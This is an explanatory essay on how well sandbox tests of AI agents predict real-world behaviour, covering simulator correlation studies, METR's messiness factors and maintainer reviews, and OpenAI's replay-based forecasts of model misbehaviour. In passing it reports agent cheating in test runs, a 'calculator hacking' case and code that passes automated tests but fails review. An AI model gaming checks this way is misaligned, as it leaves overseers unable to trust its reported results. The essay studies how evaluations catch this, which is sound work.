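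For rare harms, the ratio of the real rate to the predicted rate is more useful than the difference between them. If a sandbox predicts one false invoice per 10,000 orders and the real rate is 20 per 10,000, the error is only 0.19 percentage points, but the company will send twenty times as many false invoices as it expected. Averages can also hide where an agent fails, so *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) checks whether a simulator reproduces how robots respond to each kind of disturbance.

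### Why a few agents are not enough

The simulator for a 2019 robot navigation contest let agents slide along walls they hit. Agents learned to take shortcuts this way, but a real robot stops when it touches a wall, so the strategy was not feasible in reality. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) tested nine navigation models in a real room and a scanned copy of it. With the contest's settings, the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18. Adjusting the simulator raised the correlation to 0.844.

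This is good evidence that a single unrealistic detail can ruin a simulator's predictions, but nine models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.55 to 0.75 before the adjustment and from about 0.41 to 0.97 after it. The researchers also searched for settings that gave a high correlation, so the correlation might be lower for new models.

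*WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 from four robot control methods, each tested on several tasks and levels of difficulty. Results from the same method aren't independent, and if each method counted as one observation, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.41 to almost 1. With an observed correlation of 0.8, a tester would need about 27 agents to be confident that the true value was above 0.6.

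Agent benchmarks have the same problem. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) compared public and hidden rankings from a contest for industrial agents. The correlation was 0.69 among 20 teams on planning and −0.13 (interval about −0.64 to 0.45) among 13 teams on execution. The paper treats the execution result as suggestive only. Hidden planning scores were 11.3 points lower on average, even though the planning rankings partly agreed. The hidden tests were also benchmark tasks, so neither correlation directly measures how well public scores predict performance in deployment.

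Running few field trials adds more uncertainty. Suppose two agents have true success rates of 70% and 65%, and a company gives each 20 live orders. The worse agent will do at least as well as the better one about 43% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take nearly 500 orders per agent. A low correlation may therefore reflect noisy field data rather than a bad sandbox.

### METR's messiness factors

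Evaluators can also rate existing tasks for frictions and check whether agents do worse on tasks that have more, which takes less work than switching frictions on and off. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, did this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* using 16 "messiness" factors. One factor is limited resources, which applies if success depends on careful use of something the agent can't easily replace, such as a fixed number of guesses. Another is irreversible mistakes, which applies if a fairly weak professional would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering the best possible score during the first half of the work.

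Agents did worse on tasks with more of these factors. The number of factors explained about a quarter of the variation in success that remained after accounting for task length. A tester can't use this result to choose which frictions to simulate, because the analysis added all 16 factors together. The researchers had also picked factors they expected to cause trouble for current models, which could exaggerate the relationship. In their one experiment, the scrambled folder described earlier, the messier version was easier for o1.

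Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that this should have been METR's main result. This is a fair objection to using the average score to forecast performance on real work. It matters less for METR's main claim, which is about the rate of improvement.

METR has since studied another missing friction, review by software maintainers. In its *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automated tests on 38% of attempts at 18 real programming tasks. None of the 15 solutions METR reviewed by hand was ready to use. The four of these that had passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work on average.

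In a larger follow-up by METR (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without knowing who had written them. The maintainers accepted only 68% of comparable human-written changes, all of which had originally been accepted. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found the models' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below their automated score. The tests and the reviews covered the same code, so this gap is a scoring error and doesn't show how agents would behave if they expected a review. Deployed agents might do better because they could revise their work after a rejection. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

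### Random frictions and fitted ones

Testers often know that a friction exists but not how large it is. Liu and colleagues propose that builders of language-model agents borrow solutions from robotics, such as domain randomization, which varies the simulator's settings at random. Robotics researchers mainly use it to train robots to cope with many conditions, but it also works for testing.

A tester could draw the share of calls that time out from 0% to 10%, the delay from 1 to 60 seconds, and the restocking fee from 0% to 25%. If agent B beats agent A under nearly all of these settings, the company can choose B without knowing the exact values. This assumes that the real values lie within the ranges and that the sandbox includes the right kinds of friction. For example, a tester who only varies these three values won't discover that a bank blocks the card after five large payments. Drawing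 each value independently can also miss bad combinations, such as a busy sale day when delays, failures and stock shortages all become more common.

The other solution is to fit the simulator to logged real outcomes. Suppose that 30 of a company's last 1,000 orders timed out, and 12 of those had gone through anyway. The tester would make 3% of simulated orders time out and let 40% of those go through. Even with 1,000 orders, the 95% interval for the 40% figure is roughly 22% to 58%. In robotics, a related method learns a correction that makes simulated outcomes more realistic.

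Fitting assumes that shops will behave as they did before and that the new agent will act much like the one that produced the logs. If the old agent never ordered from five shops at once, the logs can't show how sellers or banks would react. A tester can fit the frictions the logs cover and randomize the rest. The tester should also set aside some real outcomes to check the fitted sandbox against, since it will match the data used to build it.

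### Forecasts from replayed traffic

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) is one of the most detailed checks of test forecasts against real use. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to replay conversations from earlier models, forecast how often each new model would misbehave, and compared the forecasts with real traffic. OpenAI reports there that it has begun using the method in its safety reviews.

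The researchers compared the replays with a set of prompts that had caused trouble before. For types of forbidden content whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six failures were ties on extremist content, because none of the models produced any in response to them.

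Across 60 combinations of model and misbehavior, the correlation between the rates predicted from the replays and the real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This makes the predictions look more accurate than they are, because some kinds of misbehavior are hundreds of times more common than others, and a forecast that only separated common kinds from rare ones could get most of that correlation. For GPT-5.4, the replays were not significantly better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But they had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, so they are probably most useful for detecting changes.

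The researchers also separated errors caused by the simulated environment from errors caused by differences in traffic. They had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment, so the traffic matched and any remaining error came from the environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking described earlier. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A tester can use the same comparison to decide whether to repair the sandbox or collect newer tasks.

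Forecasts are more convincing if the researchers can't adjust them to fit the outcome. Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts in advance. They revised the forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results, and disclosed later corrections that made the comparison less favorable to their method.

Outside researchers can't replay a company's private traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent OpenAI traffic. In a separate analysis, OpenAI found that 95% of predictions from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish common problems from very rare ones, but not to detect that a problem's rate has doubled.

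Replays can miss harms that are rare or new. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a replay also omits work nobody logged. If employees never trusted the old agent with large orders, replaying its records won't show how a new one handles them. OpenAI's forecasts covered ChatGPT conversations but excluded the company's coding agent, so they are weak evidence about agents that spend money.

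### What realism costs

Even sandbox tests are slow. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testing one model takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks, partly because the test software breaks and people have to check for cheating. High reliability is especially hard to measure. METR (2026) estimates that finding the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time would take about 300 very different tasks of each length, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them.

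If each live chair order cost $60 in fees, returns and staff time, doing the factorial test's 400 runs live would cost $24,000 for one agent. The runs would also be hard to repeat because prices and stock would change between them. To avoid repeating live runs, *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) recommends recording each request in a form that testers can replay.

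Money can't solve the problem of harm to people who never agreed to take part, such as those who received false invoices from business agents. Williams and colleagues point out that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the very damage that a test is supposed to predict. Replays can also cause damage if they use real services. *FIRE* (2026) describes a test of ordinary software in which replayed requests kept triggering a hidden fault in a shared ranking service, which made its workers restart. The engineers then gave the tests separate copies of the service. Over 90 days, workers in these copies exited abnormally more than 200,000 times without directly affecting the workers that served real users.

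### Between the sandbox and full deployment

A company can also release an agent in stages, as *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes. In a shadow deployment, the new agent receives real requests but its decisions have no effect. For example, it might choose chairs while an employee places the actual order. This safely shows how the agent responds to real requests, but like paper trading, it can't show whether a shop would have accepted the agent's order.

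A canary release gives the new agent a small share of the real work. This exposes the agent to every friction but may miss rare harms. If a company places 5,000 orders a year and gives the agent 1% of them, a harm that affects one order in 1,000 has a 95% chance of not appearing in the first year.

Another way to limit the damage is to give the agent a small real budget. An agent with a $200 card would encounter real fees, refusals and fraud checks, and the company could lose only $200. But the limit doesn't protect strangers, because an agent can send a thousand unwanted emails for almost nothing. Results with $200 may also not hold for $6,000, since some models become more cautious as the stated amounts grow.

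Researchers can study people's reactions more safely with consenting participants. Sellers could agree in advance to receive test orders and charge their normal fees. People playing customers could receive a real product and keep any refund they won from the agent, which would give them the personal stake that was missing from the studies of simulated users. They would still know they were in a test, and might be more patient than ordinary customers.

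Field tests can also use random assignment. In a METR trial described by AI Engineer, 16 experienced developers worked on real tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to either allow or prohibit AI use. A company could similarly show its agent a running budget on a random half of real orders and compare the effect with the one in the sandbox. It couldn't safely test every friction this way, since deliberately losing an order confirmation might cause the agent to place a duplicate order.
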